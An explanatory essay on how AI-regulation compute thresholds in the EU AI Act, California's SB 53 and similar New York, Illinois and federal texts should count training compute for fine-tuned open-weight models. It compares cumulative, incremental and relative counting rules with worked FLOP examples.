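# Counting Compute for Fine-Tuned Models: Cumulative and Incremental Rules and Their Effects on Open-Weight AI

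## What a compute threshold counts, and why derivatives pose a problem

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, or are presumed to apply, to whoever is responsible for an AI model. The European Union's AI Act uses one to identify the most capable general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 uses another to define a "frontier developer". Such a threshold is easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch and releases it, because the company knows how much computation it used and can compare that figure with the threshold.

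Many published models began as another organisation's model, which someone downloaded and trained further on their own data. The two parties usually used very different amounts of computation, and a law that counts computation must specify whether to include the first party's share. Including it can put a hobbyist with a rented chip over a threshold meant for the largest laboratories, while excluding it can let a company add a good deal of training to a strong model without any obligations under the law for the result.

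### Training compute and how to estimate it

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts the numbers a little at each step. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. Nearly all of these are multiplications and additions of decimal numbers, known as floating-point operations, so the unit is the FLOP.

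A FLOP count is a total number of operations. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do per second, which chip makers advertise. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, runs for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

For language models there is a simple estimate:

C = 6 × P × D

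Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token (the forward pass) takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, or 4. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should include only the active ones.

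Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large models of the standard "dense" type, in which every parameter is active. They also allow providers to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. Providers may choose any method so long as they judge the result accurate to within a generous 30 per cent.

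A compute threshold must also specify which operations count. To decide whether a model belongs in the Act's upper tier, the Commission uses a cumulative figure that generally covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning by the developer and generating private synthetic training data, even data that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and generating publicly available synthetic data. For models outside the upper tier, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters.

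### Why laws use compute, and where they draw the lines

Legislators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow. Compute measures neither, but it is attractive as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned model size and amount of data. Dangerous capabilities only show up in tests on a finished model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the data or the model's design.

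Training compute is linked to risk indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss tends to come with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, point out that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, and base the choice of safety measures on that scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, defends the filter by pointing to problems with the alternatives. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would crush small companies, and that measures such as the number of users are available only after release.

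The three thresholds that recur below are powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one multiplies the amount of computation by ten.

The lowest threshold is 10^23 FLOP. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose AI if it exceeds this threshold and can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is indicative and has exceptions. For example, a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must, among other things, keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

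The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can use the notification to argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless and until the Commission accepts that argument, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt the provider from any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

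SB 53 sets the highest threshold, 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the same threshold for its reporting requirements.

Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26 FLOP. They assume a low rental price and leave out salaries and experiments.

### Open weights, fine-tuning and derivatives

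Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others publish them. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Once the weights are published, the organisation that trained the model (the base-model provider) cannot in practice control who trains it further, and often does not know when someone does.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a hospital on clinical notes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) stresses that fine-tuning and the original "pre-training" use the same basic operations and differ in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effects. Pre-training is long and gives the model its general abilities, which fine-tuning then adapts with a shorter period of training.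 No technical boundary separates the two, so lawmakers who want to treat them differently have to define one.

A fine-tuned model is a derivative of its base model, as is any other model made by changing the base model's weights. Distillation, in which a developer trains a separate model to imitate an existing model's outputs, does not produce a derivative because it leaves the existing model's weights unchanged. The Commission does not count any of the existing model's compute toward the new model's total.

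Suppose someone fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, very roughly 75 million words of English. The new compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6), or 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the base run cost around $4.4 million in chip time and the fine-tuning around $30.

With B for the base model's compute and N for the new compute, the comparison simplifies. If the fine-tuner trains all the weights, P is the same in both runs, and it cancels along with the 6:

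N / B = (6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_old) = D_new / D_old

The ratio of new compute (N) to old compute (B) equals the ratio of new tokens to old tokens. Here that is 100 million to 15 trillion, or 1 to 150,000. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin on an estimate of B, which comes to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45,000 times N. The sum of B and N is therefore, for practical purposes, equal to B.

Many fine-tuners save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. This skips part of the backward pass, so their new compute is closer to 4 × P × D than to 6 × P × D, and N/B falls to about two thirds of the token ratio. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and the training reinforces the good ones, raises N/B relative to the token ratio. Every attempt requires forward passes, which the token formula misses if D includes only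 the text trained on.

The example is also small. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning compute at usually around 1 per cent of pre-training compute. The largest case they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model at 200 per cent. These figures are from 2024, but even at 14 per cent, the base model accounts for most of the total compute.

### Three ways to count

Let T be the threshold. A law can test a derivative in at least three ways:

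- Cumulative counting: B + N > T
- Incremental counting: N > T
- A relative trigger: N > r × B, where r is some fixed fraction

The European Commission uses a relative trigger with r equal to one third, and the examples below borrow that value.

The 70-billion-parameter derivative is below the upper European threshold, T = 10^25, whether we count cumulative compute or only new compute. The cumulative total is 6.3 × 10^24 plus an amount too small to show, and the new compute, N, is below T by a factor of more than 200,000. N is also far below a third of B, which is 2.1 × 10^24. None of the three rules covers the derivative, so this case alone doesn't show how the choice between them could matter.

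The three rules give different results once the base model itself exceeds the threshold. At T = 10^23, the same derivative is over the threshold under the cumulative rule, because its base model alone took 63 times that much compute, but not under the other two. The difference is starker at the upper tier, 10^25 FLOP. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it on the same 100 million tokens adds about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs perhaps $170 in chip time. The result is nearly four times the threshold under the cumulative rule but falls far short under the incremental and relative rules. At a threshold of 10^26, the fine-tuned model falls below it even under the cumulative rule.

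Under the cumulative rule, if the base model's training compute already exceeds T, the inequality holds for any N, including zero. A model trained for one more step satisfies it, and so does an unmodified copy. For derivatives of such a base, the rule therefore doesn't measure anything the fine-tuner did.

A base model just below the threshold raises the opposite concern. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who has such a model and wants a better one. Training from scratch would cross the threshold, but heavy fine-tuning of the existing model might avoid it if the law ignores the compute already used. Suppose someone trains the 70-billion-parameter model on another 10 trillion tokens. That adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The cumulative rule covers the result, and so does the relative trigger, since N is two thirds of B. The incremental rule does not, although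 a developer who trained on all 25 trillion tokens in one run would have exceeded the threshold.

The table gives the number of new tokens at which each rule starts to apply, for full fine-tuning with T = 10^25 and r = 1/3.

| Base model | Cumulative | Incremental | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, B = 6.3 × 10^24 | 8.8 trillion | 23.8 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B, B ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 | none needed | 4.1 trillion | 5.2 trillion |

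The order of strictness changes from row to row. Cumulative counting catches every derivative that incremental counting catches, because B + N is always larger than N. With r at one third, the relative trigger applies earlier than cumulative counting when B is below three quarters of T, and later than incremental counting when B is more than three times T. It falls between the other two only when B is between those values.

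The figures in the incremental column also fall steeply as the model grows. A fixed number of FLOP covers fewer tokens on a larger model, so incremental counting lets people train small models on much more data than large ones before it applies. Under the relative trigger, P cancels, as above, and the threshold becomes a share of the original token count. The Commission gives this as its reason for choosing a relative threshold.

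None of the three inequalities alone determines how to count compute when people fine-tune a model that was itself fine-tuned. A law must also define whether B is the compute used for the original model or the total used for all versions up to the latest one. Under incremental counting, ten successive fine-tuners can each stay below T even if their combined compute is well above it.

### Whether the model is regulated, and who owes the duties

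In most laws, a counting rule determines both whether a derivative is a regulated model (classification) and who must carry out the duties that follow (responsibility).

The two are linked because of how laws define the responsible party. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under cumulative counting, the person who spent $170 fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would therefore become the provider of a model with systemic risk. They would have to test the model adversarially, assess its systemic risk, report incidents, and protect its weights from theft, even though anyone can download nearly identical weights. Incremental counting removes all of those duties by treating the derivative as an unregulated model, even though almost all of its capabilities come from a base model that the law presumes to be dangerous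 enough to regulate.

Neither result is inevitable. A legislator could classify the derivative as a systemic-risk model and leave the duties with the base-model provider, or give the fine-tuner duties only for what the fine-tuning changed. Much of the disagreement over counting rules comes from people answering different questions. Those who object that cumulative counting puts too many obligations on small fine-tuners are concerned with responsibility, while those who object that incremental counting leaves powerful models outside the law are concerned with classification. A rule that handled the two separately could in principle meet both objections.

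Existing texts already distinguish some derivatives from new models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the vetoed Californian bill SB 1047 had a category of "covered model derivative" that included unmodified copies of a covered model and copies with only modest fine-tuning. The bill addressed these derivatives without treating them as new covered models. In the EU, the outcome depends on who does the training. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses, and that the compute test applies only to others. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on another 6 trillion tokens, the Commission would still consider it the same model. If anyone else did the same training, they would pass the one-third threshold and become the provider of a new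 model.

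## The case for counting the base model's compute

A compute threshold uses the amount of training compute as a stand-in for capability. A model's capabilities are in its weights, and every stage of training helped set those weights, no matter who ran it. Someone who downloads a strong model and trains it further therefore starts with nearly everything the base model can do. The main argument for cumulative counting is that if compute is to stand for capability, the count should include all the compute that went into the weights.

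The argument is strongest when two developers end up with the same model. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 38 trillion tokens. By the formula 6 × P × D, this takes 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold in California's SB 53. A second company downloads an open-weight model of the same design, already trained on the first 30 trillion of those tokens, and trains it on the other 8 trillion. Developers often save a model partway through training and resume from the saved copy, so with the same data and settings, the two companies would finish with practically the same model. Under incremental counting, the first company's total is 1.14 × 10^26 FLOP and the second's is 2.4 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the threshold, so only the first company would have any duties under the law.

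This equal-treatment argument is about which models to regulate, and it doesn't establish that a company that did a fifth of the training should carry out every duty that applies to the resulting model. It also depends on the added training being similar to the original. When a fine-tuner uses narrow data, such as customer-service transcripts, the new compute may add little general capability and can even reduce it. The base model's compute is still a fair guide to what such a derivative can do, but adding the new compute gives a regulator almost no further information.

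### A base model just below the threshold

In the example, the base model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10 per cent less than the threshold, so SB 53 imposed no duties on its provider. If the law counts only new compute, the company that trained it further has no duties either, and no one has to assess the finished model or publish anything about it, even though its total compute is 14 per cent over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about developers who use further training to avoid regulation, but a company that only wants a better model would also escape these duties. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chip time for the further training costs about $17 million, and the first $7 million is enough to reach the threshold.

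A relative trigger of one third also misses this case, because the new compute is 27 per cent of the original compute. Of the three rules, only cumulative counting covers it. An early draft of the European Commission's guidelines included a cumulative test.

When the total is only slightly over the threshold, little may be lost, because the base model was nearly as capable as the derivative and the legislature was content to leave it alone. But incremental counting puts no limit on the total. The company in the example could add almost 10^26 FLOP and finish with a model at 1.9 times the threshold. If it published the weights, another company could do the same and reach 2.9 times. None of the three developers would have any duties, while a laboratory that crossed the threshold in one run would have all of them, even if its model were much weaker.

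The argument is weaker when the base model is already over the threshold, because its provider then has duties of its own. Cumulative counting adds a second set of duties, for the fine-tuner, even though the two models may be nearly identical. This may be justified if the fine-tuner has changed something important, although the amount of compute is a poor indicator of that. It may also be justified if the law is hard to enforce against the base model's provider. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the new state laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. In practice, a state could much more easily enforce its law against a local company that fine-tunes a foreign model than against a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

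### How SB 53 counts compute

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is often cited as an example of cumulative counting. Whether it is one depends on how two of its definitions are read together. In the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Under the next paragraph, that total includes compute for "the original training run" and for any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

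This paragraph can be read in two ways. On a whole-model reading, "the original training run" is the run that produced the base model, whoever carried it out. The "preceding foundation model" can be anyone's, and the words "the developer applies" describe only the modifications. A fine-tuner would therefore add the base model's pre-training compute to their own.

On an own-compute reading, the paragraph covers only a single developer's work. A company must count its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it cannot restart the count at zero when it updates its earlier model, but it does not count another company's pre-training.

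The paragraph on its own favours the whole-model reading. It limits the modifications to those the developer applies but places no such limit on the original training run. The definition also refers to how the model "was trained" and does not specify who trained it. The limit has a purpose on this reading, since it keeps other parties' later fine-tuning out of the base-model provider's total.

However, the duties fall on frontier developers, and the definition of that term supports the own-compute reading. A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Someone who only runs a downloaded model has done neither, so SB 53 avoids one odd result of cumulative counting, where an unmodified copy of a large model passes the test.

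The whole-model reading is harder to apply to fine-tuners. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so a fine-tuner has, in a sense, trained the derivative. But if the original run and the fine-tuning are one long process, the base-model provider initiated it. Taken literally, this could make the provider of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model a frontier developer as soon as someone else trained that model past the threshold. The own-compute reading avoids this problem, because whoever used more than 10^26 FLOP on a model has clearly trained it, and whoever has begun a run of that size has initiated its training.

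The rest of the definition prevents the strange result for providers, because it covers only a person who "used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" to train the model as would meet the specifications for a frontier model. The provider in the example used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it isn't a frontier developer. But the company that continued the training used only 2.4 × 10^25, so it isn't one either. The derivative would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, and no one would owe any duties for it.

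A defender of the whole-model reading can reply that this clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model, including the paragraph on what to count. Because that paragraph includes the original run's compute, a fine-tuner would have "used" it. This reading is possible but strained, because the cross-reference supplies the amount of compute, and the clause still requires that "the person has used" that amount.

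The act's statement of purpose offers some support to both sides. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and that models from smaller companies might need additional legislation in future. Both statements suggest that legislators did not intend to regulate small fine-tuners. But courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. A court worried about the gap below the threshold could rely on that requirement.

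Published summaries don't resolve the matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes the threshold as covering "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications, but doesn't discuss what happens when one company trains a model and another modifies it. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) paraphrases the same paragraph but omits the words "the developer applies", which makes the whole-model reading look better supported than it is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces the clause about what the person has used in its list of definitions, but leaves out the paragraph on what to count.

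On balance, the whole-model reading fits the definition of a frontier model better, and the own-compute reading fits the definition of a frontier developer better. A court that adopted both readings would count the base model's compute when classifying derivatives but still impose no duties on most fine-tuners. This makes SB 53 a weaker precedent for cumulative counting than the phrase "original training run" suggests.

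The own-compute reading would also make it easier for a corporate group to avoid the compute threshold. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is large, but it has no matching provision for compute. A company could have a subsidiary do part of the training and argue that neither had used 10^26 FLOP.

For now, the ambiguity affects few base models. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts project that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

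### What a frontier developer must do

The importance of the choice of reading depends on the duties that follow. SB 53 places basic duties on every frontier developer and further duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
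| Transparency report before releasing a model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk management | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No further duty |
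| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers; notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
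| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under the whole-model reading, a hobbyist becomes a frontier developer by spending a few hundred dollars to fine-tune an open-weight model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Before uploading the result, they must publish the items in the first row, for which a model card (the short description that usually accompanies a published model) is enough. They must also report any critical safety incident they learn of involving their model, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Even if they do none of this, the Attorney General can't seek a civil penalty under the act, because the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

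These duties are far lighter than those the EU attaches to its upper tier. According to the Assembly committee, legislators narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, in part by requiring a less demanding report from developers below $500 million. Cumulative counting is therefore much less open in California than it would be in Europe to the usual complaint that it imposes a large laboratory's obligations on a small fine-tuner.

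The light duties also reduce what cumulative counting can achieve. The complaint about the model that started just below the threshold was that no one had assessed it. If the company that continued the training has revenue of $100 million, under the whole-model reading it must publish the model's languages and intended uses and report incidents, but it still doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, cumulative counting guarantees an assessment only when the company that takes the model past the threshold also has high revenue.

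### Airbnb, Cursor and Harvey

In a December 2025 Lawfare article, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, the legal writer Justin Curl asks whether a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model should count the compute used to pre-train the base model, and concludes that the statute "seems to say yes". He relies on the list of training stages in the definition of a frontier model and doesn't discuss the clause about the computing power the person has used.

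Curl describes problems with each rule. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, cumulative counting might make it a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Without cumulative counting, companies such as Cursor (which makes a programming tool), Harvey (which makes software for lawyers) and Character.AI (which offers chatbot companions) could fine-tune open-weight models and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. Curl would count cumulatively but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

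Curl's examples show that the two errors affect different kinds of company, but they depend on an incomplete account of the law. He writes that SB 53 applies to companies with revenues above $500 million, but smaller frontier developers also have basic duties under it. Cumulative counting would therefore cover anyone who fine-tunes a large enough model, not just companies of Airbnb's size, though most would only have to provide a short report and incident notices. It also does less about companies like Cursor and Harvey than his account implies, because any of them with revenue below $500 million would be covered but wouldn't have to assess catastrophic risk.

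The Airbnb example has another weakness. SB 53 regulates only foundation models, which must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Airbnb could argue that a customer-service model isn't designed for generality, even though Qwen is. If that argument succeeded, the clearest case of over-inclusion would disappear without a change to the counting rule. But Harvey could make a similar argument about a model for legal work, and the law would again be under-inclusive. Much would depend on whether a court considered what the fine-tuner designed the derivative to do or what the derivative could still do.

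Counting cumulatively is difficult when a provider does not disclose the base model's compute. Alibaba did not disclose Qwen's training compute, as Curl notes, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure whether a derivative was over the threshold. Where a provider publishes the number of active parameters (P) and training tokens (D), a fine-tuner can estimate the compute as 6 × P × D. That estimate would leave out much of the compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so it could miss a base model close to the threshold.

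Curl also suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's compute in distillation, where a "student" model imitates a "teacher" and can come close to its capabilities with far less compute. This follows from the equal-treatment argument, because if inherited capability is the reason to count the base model's compute, it is also a reason to count the teacher's, even though the student inherits no weights. SB 53's wording does not extend that far, because training a separate student is not a modification of a preceding model. Anyone who defends cumulative counting on grounds of equal treatment must either accept the much wider count or explain why weights matter more than capabilities. The best available explanation is probably the practical one that a derivative has one identifiable base model, while a student may have learned from several teachers and from data whose origin no one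 recorded.

Curl hopes that California's Department of Technology will settle these questions and describes it as able to update the definition, but the statute doesn't give it that power. The department must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to enact them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a regulated developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether it has already issued any guidance on the definition.

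Three of the criteria that the statute requires the department to consider bear directly on fine-tuning. Developers should, where possible, be able to find out before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Incremental counting does well on the first two because fine-tuners can estimate their own compute in advance. Cumulative counting does equally well on them when the base model is known to be far above the threshold, but badly when the provider has kept the base model's compute secret. Outsiders would have trouble verifying the compute under either rule without access to records.

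### The same definition in New York, Illinois and Congress

The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere. Several legislatures have borrowed California's wording, but small differences between the versions affect who would count as a frontier developer.

New York copied both definitions from SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, changes only the cross-references and keeps the clause about what the person "has used, or intends to use", so it has the same ambiguity as California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use,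 host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but that list does not mention fine-tuning.

New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A university laboratory there could therefore fine-tune a frontier model for research without becoming a frontier developer, even under cumulative counting. SB 53 has no such exemption.

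The engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's definition of a frontier model but changes the definition of a frontier developer. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and drops the separate requirement that the person has used that much compute. This definition could still mean that the developer's own training must use more than 10^26 FLOP. But it could also refer to the total compute that went into the model, in which case a fine-tuner would qualify more easily than in California.

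Lawyers who have summarised the enacted law don't treat this as a significant change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the definitions in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the count as including the original training run and any material modifications to a preceding foundation model, which still doesn't settle whose compute counts. For a large company that fine-tunes models, the answer matters more in Illinois than in California, because Illinois also requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

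Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the Illinois bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer without a separate clause about the person's own compute.

| Text | Status | Must the developer have used the threshold amount? | Test for a "large" frontier developer |
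|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, in an explicit clause | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes, in the same words | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No separate clause | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | No separate clause | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |

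The terms in the last column would help a company in Airbnb's position, because its revenue alone would not put it in the federal bill's large tier. It would also need to have spent $1 billion on developing AI. If a court adopted the whole-model reading, small fine-tuners would be worse off than in California, because any frontier developer that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that that draft included a revenue threshold in its definition of "frontier developer."

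The FRONTIER Act has its own drafting problem. Where SB 53 includes compute for "other material modifications", the federal bill includes compute for any "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as publishing its weights or adding a feature. Publishing weights uses no training compute, so the defined term makes little sense in a rule about what compute to count. The definition also covers only changes to frontier models, but in the hardest case the preceding model has not yet reached the threshold. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), repeats the phrase "substantial modification" without addressing either point.

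If Congress passed the bill, these words would matter more than California's. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes the bill as a federal version of the SB 53 and RAISE framework that would permanently pre-empt the states. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications and could later raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The criteria could clarify which changes are substantial, but the bill doesn't direct the Under Secretary to decide whether "the original training run" includes a run by another company.

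## The case for counting only new compute

The best argument for not counting another company's training run is that a person's legal duties should depend on what they did and can account for.

Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B did not choose its original training data and knows only what Meta published about the original run. A law that treats them as the provider of the whole model may require documents that only Meta holds. They do know what data they used for fine-tuning, how long the chips ran and what they wanted to change.

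Incremental counting also ties the threshold to what a developer spends. Heim and Koessler consider this an advantage of measuring compute, because compute is expensive and a high threshold therefore applies only to organisations that can afford to comply. Cumulative counting breaks that link, because it adds the base model's compute to the total of a fine-tuner who didn't pay for it.

One objection is that businesses are often responsible for things they did not make, as a carmaker is for brakes it bought from a supplier. But a carmaker can require the supplier by contract to hand over test records, and someone who downloads free weights usually has no such leverage. Still, a fine-tuner who can't describe the pre-training can test the finished model and report incidents, since neither requires knowing how the weights were made. The argument is therefore strong against duties to document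 training but much weaker against duties to test.

### Heim and Koessler's reasons for measuring only pre-training

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the measured total altogether, for three reasons:

- Scaling laws, the empirical curves that relate compute to performance, describe pre-training compute. In 2024 there was no equivalent for fine-tuning, so they saw no empirical basis for a threshold on the sum of the two.
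- Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that adding it barely changes the total.
- Developers fine-tune the same base model many times, and often they are not the company that trained it. Measuring every version again, and perhaps reporting and testing it again, would be "extremely burdensome" and would bring many more people under the law.

Supporters of counting only new compute accept that fine-tuning matters, and cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would allow for this when choosing the threshold and testing models. They would have evaluators fine-tune the base model themselves to bring out its full abilities, then repeat the tests periodically and whenever the enhanced versions amount to a new model family.

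Heim and Koessler's position differs from incremental counting. They count only the base model's compute, so their test is B > T whatever the value of N, while the incremental test is N > T. Either test can cover a model that the other leaves out. Let T be 10^26 FLOP, and suppose a fine-tuner adds 10^21 FLOP to a base model that took 2 × 10^26. The derivative is at twice the threshold on Heim and Koessler's measure but far below it under incremental counting. Now suppose a company adds 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning to a base model that took 5 × 10^25. Incremental counting covers the result, but Heim and Koessler's measure puts it at half the threshold.

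Two of their reasons count against testing N alone. If fine-tuning compute is tiny and has no established relationship to capability, it is a poor basis for deciding which derivatives to regulate. Only the practical reason supports leaving fine-tuners out, and it is an objection only to repeating the paperwork and tests for each derivative. A law could avoid that repetition under any counting rule by giving fine-tuners lighter duties.

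### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning compute is no longer small for every derivative. In March 2026 Cursor, the programming-tool company in Curl's example, confirmed that it had built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), which makes N about three times B. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same checkpoint. Cursor says 85 per cent of its compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning, which makes N about 5.7 times B. In 2024, Heim and Koessler's highest ratio of N to B, excluding the robotics model, was 0.14.

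These are Cursor's figures for its own product, and it is unclear which operations the company counted. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's remark as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different quantity. But the error would have to be very large for the older generalisation to hold. If the true ratio for Composer 2 were a tenth of what Robinson's figure implies, it would still be about twice 0.14.

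Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it sometimes uses less than 0.01 per cent as much as pre-training. The exceptions are likely to come from well-funded companies, which are also the fine-tuners a regulator would most want to know about.

Composer 2 also makes it harder to say what "pre-training only" means. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor began with what it calls continued pretraining, on a large, mostly code data mix. It then trained the model briefly on longer sequences and selected coding tasks before starting reinforcement learning. If the continued pretraining counts, Heim and Koessler's measure becomes partly cumulative, because it adds two companies' runs together. If it doesn't, a company can do any amount of ordinary pre-training on someone else's weights without changing the count.

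The point about scaling laws has held up better, though the newer evidence comes from very small models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixed the total compute budget and varied the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, models performed best with nearly all of it used for pre-training. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning compute therefore improves performance, and researchers can measure by how much.

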